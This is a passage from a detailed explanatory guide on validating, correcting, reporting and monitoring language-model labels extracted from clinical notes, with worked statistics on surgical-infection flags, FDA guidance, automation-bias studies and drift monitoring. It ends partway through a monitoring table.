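The FDA recommends including such an analysis in the protocol, the study's written plan. The protocol should specify which error rates the researchers will use and how they will measure them. Researchers can also run the analysis before the study to find out whether the study is worth doing. M14, an international guideline on drug safety studies that the FDA issued in final form in March 2026, also describes using the method to plan a study and to interpret its results.

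The method can show that a conclusion is fragile, but whether it does depends on the ranges the researchers choose. A team that assumes equal specificity for both drugs will not get the result in the last row of the table.

### Combining all the labels with a checked sample

In the third approach, the model labels every chart, experts review a random sample of them, and the researchers use the sample to correct the total. This doesn't require a separate estimate of sensitivity and specificity. One family of these methods is called prediction-powered inference.

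Suppose a research group wants the infection rate in a very large set of labeled charts, and experts have checked 1,000 of them at random. The group could ignore the model and use only the experts' answers. Alternatively, it could start from the share of all charts that the model flagged, then adjust for the model's average error in the sample:

plain combined estimate = flagged share of all charts + (infection rate in the sample − flagged share of the sample)

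Suppose the model flags 4.74% of all charts but, by chance, flags 55 of the 1,000 sampled charts, or 5.5%. The experts find 23 infections in the sample, so their answers alone give a rate of 2.3%. The plain combined estimate is 4.74% + 2.3% − 5.5% = 1.54%. The true rate is 2%, so the adjustment overcorrected in this sample.

The plain method treats eight extra flags in the sample as if they were eight extra infections. But only 38% of flagged patients are infected, so eight extra flags should add only about three. A better formula gives the labels a weight, w:

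weighted estimate = infection rate in the sample + w × (flagged share of all charts − flagged share of the sample)

With w = 0, the formula ignores the model, and with w = 1 it gives the plain combined estimate. For a yes-or-no label and a very large set of charts, the best weight has a simple form:

w = PPV − infection rate among unflagged patients = 0.380 − 0.002 ≈ 0.38

In the example, the weighted estimate is 2.3% + 0.38 × (4.74% − 5.5%) = 2.0%. It won't usually land so neatly on the true value, but it is more precise on average. The 95% margin depends on how much the expert's answer minus w times the label varies from chart to chart:

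margin = 1.96 × √(variance of [expert answer − w × label] ÷ number of checked charts)

| Method | w | Variance | Margin with 1,000 checked charts | Checked charts needed for the same margin without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers only | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.9 points | 1,000 |
| Plain combined estimate | 1 | 0.0306 | 1.1 points | 640 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.38 | 0.0132 | 0.7 points | 1,490 |

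The plain method wastes the equivalent of 360 chart reviews, while the weighted method gains the equivalent of about 490. Reviewing that many charts at 15 minutes each would take more than 120 hours.

**Why poor labels can make an estimate worse.** Every false alarm in the sample adds noise to the correction, and if there are many, the noise outweighs the information from the true flags. The plain method improves on the experts' answers only when the best weight is above 0.5, which for a rare outcome means a PPV slightly above 50%. The infection label is below that threshold at a 2% infection rate but would exceed it at 10%, where its PPV is 77%.

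The Stanford tool is a more extreme case. With its error rates, the same 2% infection rate and 1,000 checked charts, the plain method would have a margin of 2.8 points, compared with 0.9 for the experts' answers alone. The best weight would be only about 0.06, and using it would barely reduce the margin below 0.9. Weighting mostly prevents a poor label from making the estimate less precise.

### Sampling some charts more heavily

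The checked charts don't have to be a simple random sample, as long as the researchers know each chart's chance of selection. A related method, design-based supervised learning, uses those chances to build a corrected value for each patient:

corrected value = label + (expert answer − label) ÷ chance of selection

For patients whose charts nobody reviewed, the corrected value is the label. If experts review one chart in ten, a false alarm they find gets 1 − 10 = −9, and a missed infection gets 10. These values make no sense for an individual patient, but they average out to the correct rate. Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression, a model that adjusts for differences such as age or type of operation. The Rogan–Gladen formula is awkward to apply there.

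The stratified sample described earlier, with every flagged chart and 1,000 unflagged ones, suits this method well. It gave a poor estimate of the label's sensitivity, but it gives a much better estimate of the infection rate, 2.0% with a plausible range of about 1.8% to 2.5%. Reviewing the same number of charts at random, without using the labels, would give a range of about 1.3% to 2.7%.

To compare the two drugs, researchers need an expert-checked sample of charts from each group. With 1,000 randomly selected charts per drug and the best weight for each, the 95% range for a relative risk of 2.0 would be about 1.3 to 3.0. With the experts' answers alone, it would be 1.2 to 3.4. Both ranges are far wider than the misleading one from half a million uncorrected labels, but they are centered on the correct relative risk.

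All of these methods fail if the sample doesn't represent the full set of charts. Charts that reviewers picked because they were short or easy to open may contain fewer labeling errors than the rest. If the model or prompt changed partway through the labeling, a sample from before the change can't be used to correct the labels made after it. The methods also treat the experts' answers as correct, so any mistakes the experts made remain in the result.

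### What the FDA asks of a study protocol

The 2024 FDA guidance covers studies that companies submit to support a decision about a drug's safety or effectiveness. It isn't binding, and a hospital that publishes its own study has no duty to follow it, but the same information would help any reader. If a study uses AI to extract data, the FDA says the protocol should specify:

- the assumptions and parameters of the algorithm;
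- the source of the data used to build it;
- whether experts supervised its development by supplying or reviewing data;
- the results of validation, with the measures used.

The protocol and analysis plan should also document how the extraction could affect data quality. For a language model, "parameters" would reasonably include the prompt, the model version, its settings and the rules for selecting notes. Researchers who can't find out what data went into a commercial model can say so in the protocol.

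The FDA also distinguishes two definitions of each variable. The conceptual definition is what the researchers mean by an infection, such as pus from the incision within 30 days of the operation. The operational definition is how they identify it in the data, here a "yes" from a particular model and prompt on a particular set of notes. Validation tests how well the operational definition matches the conceptual one.

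The guidance describes several levels of validation. For a study with 5,000 patients on each drug and the risks in the first example, they would compare as follows, at 15 minutes per chart:

| Approach | Charts | Hours | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every patient | 10,000 | 2,500 | Reviewers' own mistakes |
| Check every flagged patient | 561 | 140 | Missed infections |
| Check a random sample of 1,000 per drug | 2,000 | 500 | Errors outside the sample, which need a statistical correction |

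The FDA regards checking every patient as the most rigorous option but accepts that it may not be feasible. It says that a moderate-to-low PPV might warrant checking all potential cases, and 38% is surely low enough. Checking all potential cases is also the most efficient option for this study. Reviewers would reject the false alarms and confirm 180 infections on drug A and 90 on drug B, which gives a relative risk of 2.0 with a range of about 1.6 to 2.6. This result is more precise than the combined estimate and takes less than a third of the hours.

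Removing the false alarms also corrects for unequal specificity, but not for unequal sensitivity. If the label caught 90% of infections on drug A but only 80% on drug B, reviewers would confirm 180 and 80 infections, and the relative risk would be 2.25 instead of the true 2. Researchers should therefore also read some unflagged charts from each group.

The agency prefers validation on a representative sample of the study's own patients. If researchers rely on an earlier validation, it should ideally come from the same data source and a similar population, and they need to justify applying it to the new study. For chart review, the agency recommends trained reviewers, a standard procedure and a measure of agreement such as kappa.

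Studies of medical devices fall under separate guidance. The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) says that data from the narrative part of clinical notes may be reliable enough to support a decision. The company has to assess whether the data are relevant and reliable for the question, and describe any transformations it made.

### The draft credibility framework

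In January 2025, the agency proposed a more detailed procedure for AI in drug studies. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, or internal uses such as drafting documents that don't affect patient safety or the reliability of study results. The procedure has seven steps:

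1. **Define the question.** Here, it is whether patients on drug A get more infections than patients on drug B.
2. **Define the context of use.** The researchers state what the label does in the study and what other evidence they will use. "The label alone decides who had an infection" is a different context from "the label selects charts for expert review".
3. **Assess the model risk.** This combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequences of a wrong decision.
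4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The plan describes the model, its development data and the test, in as much detail as the risk requires.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results** and any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate** for that context of use.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how the third step works. A manufacturer uses AI to check the volume of an injectable drug in every vial. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequences are serious. But staff also measure a sample from each batch, which reduces the model's influence, so the FDA rates the overall risk as medium. In another example, AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and the risk is high.

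By the same reasoning, an infection label that alone determines the main result of a drug safety study would probably be high risk. If experts checked all the flagged charts, the label would have less influence, but a wrong decision about the drug would have the same consequences.

For the fourth step, the FDA wants test data that are independent of the data used to develop the model, an explanation of how the researchers determined the correct answers, and performance figures with confidence intervals. If people work with the model, the test should measure how well they perform together. So if reviewers check flagged charts, the study should report the error rates of the automated label both alone and after review.

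If the label is inadequate at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, or change the modeling approach. It can also revise or reject the proposed use. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with the agency before carrying out the plan. This is sensible when an inadequate label could mean reviewing thousands of charts again.

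The framework was still a draft in the fall of 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft, and the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the drug guidances issued between January 12 and October 20, 2026. The timing of a final version is hard to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left, although the acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that the agency's drug center also plans guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

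Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Both terms appear on its website during the transition, so a search for a final version should include both.

### What a paper should report

A reader who wants to judge or repeat the study needs to know how the researchers produced the labels and how often they were wrong. For the comparison of drug A and drug B, the paper or its supplement should include:

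- **Model version.** The exact name and version, the settings, the dates when it processed the notes, and whether anything changed during that time. "GPT-4" or "Claude" alone is not enough, because several versions share each name.
- **Prompt and input.** The full prompt, the types of notes and the time period covered, how the pipeline shortened long charts, and what happened when the model gave no usable answer. The paper should also say whether the notes revealed which drug the patient had received.
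- **Validation sample.** How the researchers chose the charts, how many they reviewed, who reviewed them, how often reviewers agreed, and whether they could see the model's answer or the patient's treatment. The paper should say explicitly that these charts played no part in writing the prompt, because some machine-learning researchers use "validation" for data that help to tune a model.
- **Errors by group.** The numbers of correct flags, false alarms, missed infections and correct negatives for each drug, with the sampling rates. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and PPV from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from an overall accuracy or F1 score.
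- **Correction.** The method and formula, the uncorrected result alongside the corrected one, and a range that includes uncertainty about the label's errors. If the researchers made no correction, they should explain why and show how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion.

The counts by group are the most important of these for a comparison. Suppose a paper reports only that its label had a specificity of 96% across all patients. The specificity could be the same for both drugs, or it could be 95% for drug A and 97% for drug B, which would make two equally safe drugs look 41% apart. Publishing the counts for each drug lets readers distinguish these cases if the sample is large enough. With only 100 uninfected charts per drug, the researchers would expect five false alarms for drug A and three for drug B in the second case, a difference that could easily be chance.

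## Using automated labels in patient care

The harm that a wrong label can do to a patient depends on where staff see it.

### From label to decision

The infection label can reach a clinician in four forms. A worklist adds the chart to those that infection specialists read on Monday, and a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of their time. An alert interrupts the surgeon, who may call the patient back or prescribe an antibiotic. A summary includes the label as one clause among dozens, such as "wound healed without infection", and a busy reader has little reason to single it out. The label can also be written back to a field in the record, where staff can find it years later and other programs can use it without anyone looking at it.

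Worklists and alerts show staff only positive answers, but a summary or a stored value can also contain a "no". In the example of 10,000 operations, 9,526 patients would get "infection: no", which would be wrong for 20 of them, or one in 476. Anyone who spot-checks a few of these answers will find them correct and probably stop checking.

But a "no" is much less reliable for a patient who looks ill. Suppose half of all patients with red, draining wounds have an infection. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, about 9% of those labeled "no" would be infected.

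### How one false "no" spreads

An incorrect automated label can spread through a patient's record and affect later care. Suppose a patient returns with cloudy drainage nine days after a bowel operation. The surgeon never typed the word "infection", so the model labels the case "no infection" and the label is saved in the record. A template then copies it into a nurse's follow-up note, and once the nurse signs the note, "no infection" appears under a clinician's name. A resident later copies the paragraph into a referral letter, which a summary tool shortens to "uncomplicated recovery". A year later, the patient needs a hernia repair. A program that estimates surgical risk counts no earlier wound infection, and the new surgeon, who has read only the summary, plans the operation as if there had been none. A clinician could still correct the mistake by checking the original note, but neither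 the letter nor the summary links to it.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should measure the safety of AI-written notes after signing, because staff and software go on to copy, summarize and code signed notes, so a small error can grow. The wording can also become stronger with reuse. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a real summary described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe".

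In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether one model's error reappears in another model's output. They sampled 300 hospital stays from a research database that predates language models. A model inserted a diagnosis, worded as an open possibility, that appeared nowhere else in the patient's record. Other models then wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary, once from the altered record and once from a matched version without the diagnosis.

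The main model repeated 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness, and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the summaries repeated a diagnosis, they nearly always kept it as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses lacked support. Seven of those 14 appeared in the rewritten summaries, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or changed the patient's treatment. The experiment tested only one round of rewriting by openly available models. It also used false diagnoses, so it can't show how often models would repeat a false "no".

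*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case in London involving a healthy man in his mid-20s who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, a tool that suggests codes and a summary for incoming documents. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, probable heart disease and a set of drugs with doses, and it placed the hospital in "Health City". The employee who checked it noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The man was then invited to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. When a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, he and the nurse found that the entry was marked "generated by Annie AI".

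### Keeping the source visible

That tag made the London error easy to trace. A hospital that writes labels back to patient records should show beside each label that a model produced it, which version ran and when, and whether anyone has reviewed it. The tag needs to appear in every template and summary that uses the label, because few readers will open a separate screen to look for it.

When the model answers "yes", the record can also link to the supporting sentence, here "Lower end of incision red, cloudy drainage." A surgeon can read that in seconds and decide whether it means infection. There is no sentence to link to when the model answers "no" because it found no sign of infection. The record could instead show "no infection found in four notes, March 1 to 10", so that a later reader knows the model never received the March 20 note. The simplest option is to keep negative answers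 out of the record. The hospital would lose little, because staff already assume most surgical patients have no infection.

**Separate storage** keeps a model's answers apart from facts that clinicians entered. FHIR-Former does this by saving its scores as risk assessments rather than diagnoses. A specialist who confirms an infection can make a new entry under their own name and leave the model's label unchanged. Programs that need confirmed diagnoses can then ignore the model's entries.

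Separate storage also lets the pipeline leave AI-written text out of the next model's input. In a second test by Liu and colleagues, AI summaries of earlier notes made up half of the record. The final summary's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the record was padded with the same amount of copied human text. When a model only reworded the human text, the final summary's similarity to the clinician's own barely changed. The lower rating therefore probably came from what the AI summaries included or left out.

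Correcting a label's stored value does not change copies already in signed notes, letters to other hospitals or research extracts. If each label has an identifier and templates insert it along with the value, software can list the documents that contain the label. Staff can then add corrections and notify anyone who received a copy. Text copied by hand will usually have lost the identifier, so staff also need to search the patient's later notes for phrases such as "no infection".

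### What a clinician's review catches

Clinician review is the safeguard usually cited for automated output, and the FDA's criteria for decision-support software depend partly on such review being possible. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Some notes of telephone calls, for example, included a physical examination. In a subsample, the failure rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strictly the reviewing models judged each suspected error.

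Clinicians also make mistakes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries and 12 in clinician-written ones.

Human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, cites a study in which the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people edited them. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described catching a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. A clinician who was in the room can recognize such errors, but someone reviewing an infection label may never have met the patient. Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements.

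Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias, which concerns the FDA. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice, for example by treating an infection that the patient doesn't have. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a surgeon skips a wound check.

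### Experiments with planted errors

In a randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unmodified advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with the unmodified advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 20. About 70% of participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

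The average covers all six cases. If both groups scored the same on the three unaltered cases, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Some of that gap may come from losing good advice and some from following bad advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two.

Other experiments compared wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. The experiment closest to the infection label used mammograms, because the supposed AI suggested a single category for each scan. The 27 radiologists first read ten scans with correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 scans of which 12 had wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning,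 gives the results for the wrong suggestions:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those scans wrong. Real tools may produce a different error rate, and a radiologist who knows a product's weaknesses might be more careful.

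*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, is more reassuring. It tested a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, the analysis compared the notes as a group, so it doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

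Together, the experiments justify assuming that review has its own error rate. Suppose infection specialists confirm all 180 true infections on the label's list but also accept 10% of the 294 false alarms. The record would then contain 29 false infections, about one in seven of those confirmed.

### Designs that help reviewers

Citations are the most common aid, but they can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI answer with citations to medical literature, judged whether the citations supported it and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

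The citations helped when the AI was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so some of that difference may reflect harder questions.

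A link to the patient's own notes is easier to check than a link to a journal article, but it can also mislead. For example, the infection label may accurately quote "cloudy drainage" from a paragraph about an earlier operation. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) say in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that hospitals must test whether citations are faithful to their sources. The link for the infection label should open the whole note, with its date and author.

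**Highlighting** draws attention to the passages most likely to contain errors. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed software that marks summary statements that the source may not support and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. A second model scores each sentence, and the team uses labeled examples to set cutoffs that keep the expected rate of missed errors below a chosen limit.

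In a small randomized study, three clinicians completed 75 reviews. Without the software, they noticed 50.4% of the omissions. With it, the clinicians and the highlighting together identified 79.0%, but this figure includes omissions that the software highlighted and the clinicians did not mark. The clinicians themselves marked only 60.3%, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance. They corrected unsupported statements at similar rates whether or not the statements were highlighted. Reviews took about the same time on average with the software (11.3 minutes) as without it (11.4). On long records, the software marked more than 60% of the source sentences as possible omissions, so it did little to narrow down what the reader had to check.

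In a **forced choice**, reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and many still abandoned correct answers after seeing the model's. The first answer is still useful because the hospital can send disagreements to a second reader. Using a forced choice for the infection label would require specialists to read all 474 flagged charts properly instead of glancing at the highlighted sentence, which would take about 119 hours a year at 15 minutes per chart.

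Sampling audits measure whether reviewers are checking the labels. A hospital could mix 20 old charts with known wrong labels into a test copy of the worklist, to keep the false labels out of the real record. This would take about five hours of reviewers' time. If they caught 19 of the 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. Even with this imprecision, the audit would expose a reviewer who accepts every label.

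Careful checking can use up the time a tool was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in 24 AI drafts but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything. *For the record* cites a simulation in which editing an AI draft took an average of 4.5 minutes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which AI drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. A hospital that expects large time savings should check whether its estimate includes the time needed for proper review.

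### Balancing misses and false alarms

Specialists read only the charts that a screening list flags, so the list should be broad enough to miss few cases, even if it includes many false alarms. A label that triggers action without review must produce far fewer false alarms, because nobody will catch them. The table compares three versions of the label for 10,000 operations with 200 infections. The broad version has the error rates of the Stanford infection tool, and the strict version has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%.

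| Version | Missed infections | False alarms | PPV | Hours to review all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 2,999 | 6% | 800 |
| Original | 20 | 294 | 38% | 119 |
| Strict | 60 | 49 | 74% | 47 |

For a screening list, the choice is between the broad and original versions. The broad version finds 20 more infections but adds 2,725 charts, which means about 34 hours of review for each extra infection. If reviewers worked as fast as Cleveland Clinic's infection staff, who take two minutes per chart, each extra infection would take about 4.5 hours. A hospital might accept 4.5 hours but not 34.

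If the label is used without human review, the strict version is the natural starting point. Switching to the original version would find 40 more infections and add 245 false alarms, about six for each extra infection. That could be acceptable if the software only sends patients a message asking them to check their wound, but it would be a poor trade if the software wrote "infection: yes" in the record. Even the strict version would be wrong about a quarter of the patients it flagged, so a specialist should confirm each infection before the software records it.

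Summaries involve a different trade-off, because the reader can still open the chart. Bedi and colleagues suggest allowing more missed errors where someone will check the source anyway, and fewer where an omission would be harmful, as in a discharge medication plan.

### Whether to tell patients

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them when they use AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). In the same survey, 46% didn't know whether their providers had ever used AI in their care, and only 16% said they had. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) contrasts that 16% with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a physician may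 use AI for work that doesn't involve a particular patient.

The legal argument for telling patients about AI is based on consent. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) points out that US courts already treat who makes a medical judgment as relevant to consent, for example when a trainee takes part in an operation. It proposes that providers disclose the use of AI once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Providers would not have to explain the technology or offer care without it.

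A further, practical argument is that patients catch mistakes. According to AInauten, a news digest summarizing a Guardian report, the watchdog Healthwatch England found that patients had noticed errors in AI-written consultation records that their GPs had missed. One woman's summary wrongly stated that she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage.

The case against a general duty to notify patients is that it could produce notices that nobody reads. Hospitals don't list the other software behind a diagnosis, and if AI is used in most charts, a notice on every document would tell patients very little. Some patients might refuse a useful tool or worry about a harmless one, and those who can't opt out couldn't act on the notice. A hospital might also treat a signed form as permission to check the AI less carefully.

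These objections are convincing for background uses. A list that specialists use only to count infections does not change anyone's treatment, so a line in the hospital's general privacy information should be enough. The objections are much weaker for alerts and write-back. A surgeon who calls a patient back can easily mention that a program flagged the notes and the surgeon then read them. A stored label should keep its tag in the patient's online view of the record, next to a way to report an error.

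Hospitals must also tell patients the truth about human review. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI in clinical decisions than providers assumed, but cared greatly about human oversight. If a hospital tells patients that a clinician checks every infection label, that clinician needs enough time to open the note for each one.

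## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the tool

Local validation tests a tool with one model, on one set of notes, over one period. Any of these can change later, and the tool's accuracy can change with them. Yet *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

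### Why an accurate tool gets worse

Conventional predictive models learn from the records of particular patients, so they tend to become less accurate as the patient population changes. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals can't assume the same decline in language models, because these aren't trained for one task in one population. The accuracy of language models depends more on the prompt and on where and how staff use them.

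The most abrupt change comes when a supplier replaces the model. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put the same 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Average scores rose on all three tests between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the newer model was reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points. Almost all of that loss disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format, but a database field that accepts only "yes" or "no" would still reject an answer with such a difference.

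Chen and colleagues found something similar when they tested 12 models on clinical notes about lung disease. Two models that were new at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, possibly because of the strict output format. Detailed prompts may also be more likely to produce errors after an upgrade. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that after a move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, 4.8% of labels for search results became wrong with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a prompt built on a rubric. An infection prompt that contains the national surveillance criteria is more like the rubric prompt.

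A hospital may not notice that a tool's underlying model has been replaced if the product keeps its name. Zhang (2026) notes in *Same Name, Moving Target* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions.

Changes to note templates are harder to document. The tool that looks for side effects of cancer treatment in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* scored lower on 884 new notes in a three-month silent run than it had on past records. Its developers attribute the drop to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients, but don't separate the two. Notes also change gradually without anyone redesigning them. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that clinic notes at one academic center grew 60% longer between 2009 and 2018. Some changes do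 no harm. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, were testing a Stanford model on live data when a record system update renamed medications, and the model's accuracy held.

Broken data feeds are better documented. *From compute to care* reports that during the silent run of CHARTwatch, an early-warning system for hospital patients, the team found faulty database connections and had to stop using medication data and nurses' notes. The hospital also switched to a more sensitive version of a heart-damage test, so the team had to rescale the results.

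*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four conventional AI systems in one large health organization for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody altered the models. The sepsis model's AUC fell from 80% to 75%, and an imaging model's fell from 86% to 79%. Predicted risks also matched actual outcomes less well, and this decline was associated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. The association doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline, but it is a good reason for hospitals to monitor their data feeds.

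Patients do change, though. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* studied a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration. Several of the score's inputs probably changed together, since patients who use less care may also have fewer laboratory tests, which makes the cause of any drift hard to isolate. A change in patients can also make a tool look faulty. If better prevention halved the infection rate in the example of 10,000 operations, the label would flag 387 patients instead of 474 and its PPV would fall from 38% to 23%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

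Finally, clinicians may start using AI to write the notes that the tool reads. Liu and colleagues found that summaries of such notes were lower in quality for all seven models tested, and that the loss grew with the share of AI-written text. The loss was modest, about half the usual difference between two runs on the same record. A drafting tool could also make the infection label less reliable if it shortens "cloudy drainage" to "some drainage", which removes evidence needed to assign the label.

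### A plan with three layers

Stanford monitors its deployed tools in three layers, which Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, call system integrity, performance and impact. For each measure, the plan states when someone reviews it, who must act and what they should do. A plan for the infection label could look like this:

| Layer | Measure | Frequency | Owner | Threshold and action |
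|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system run? | Notes received, unusable answers, patients flagged | Daily for notes and answers, weekly for flags | IT application owner | Notes down by more than 10%, or a week with no flags: pause the list and find the fault |
| Is the output right? | PPV in checked charts; misses among infections found by other routes | Monthly for PPV, quarterly for misses | Data scientist | Result outside the control limits: review the errors and retest |
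| Does it change what staff do? | Share of flags opened, time to review, share of flags rejected | Monthly | Infection prevention lead | A third of flags unread, or almost none rejected: interview staff and audit the reviews |

The division of ownership follows a practice described by IHI, a health care quality nonprofit, in which a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests also watching IT tickets and clusters of overrides, and holding an extra review after any incident or system update. Many changes are known in advance, so the owners can keep a calendar of new templates, software updates and laboratory tests.

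The first layer deserves the closest attention because its data arrive immediately. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists missing or late correct answers among the main obstacles to monitoring. In Kopanitsa's study, the confirmed outcome took up to eight weeks to arrive, while missing inputs were visible as soon as the model ran. At six notes per patient, the infection label would receive about 1,150 notes a week. If notes stopped arriving from a clinic that writes a quarter of them, the drop would be obvious within days.

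IHI says most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. Kellogg and colleagues propose pooling error reports from tools that use the same model for similar jobs. In their hypothetical example, three summary tools each omit information too rarely to reveal a pattern, but the combined reports show that omissions occur when the input is too long. Pooling works for faults the tools share, but it could hide a fault in one tool's prompt, so high-risk uses still need their own checks.

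### What the control charts can detect

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that random variation rarely crosses. For a count, the usual limits are:

average ± 3 × √average

The label flags 474 patients a year, or 9.1 a week, so the weekly limits are roughly 0 and 18. A week with no flags therefore signals a fault. But if the label began to miss half of the patients it used to flag, the hospital would wait almost two years, on average, for such a week. Adding up eight weeks of flags would reveal the drop much sooner, because the average is then 73 and the lower limit is 47.

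For PPV, staff check 50 charts a month. The label flags only about 40 patients a month, so they can check all of those and ten unflagged charts. At 15 minutes each, this takes 12.5 hours. The limits for a share are:

PPV ± 3 × √(PPV × (1 − PPV) ÷ number of flagged charts checked)

With 40 flagged charts and a PPV of 38%, the limits are 15% and 61%.

| Measure | Usual value | Result that signals a fall | Fall it has an 80% chance of detecting |
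|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in one week | 9 | None | Almost all flags lost |
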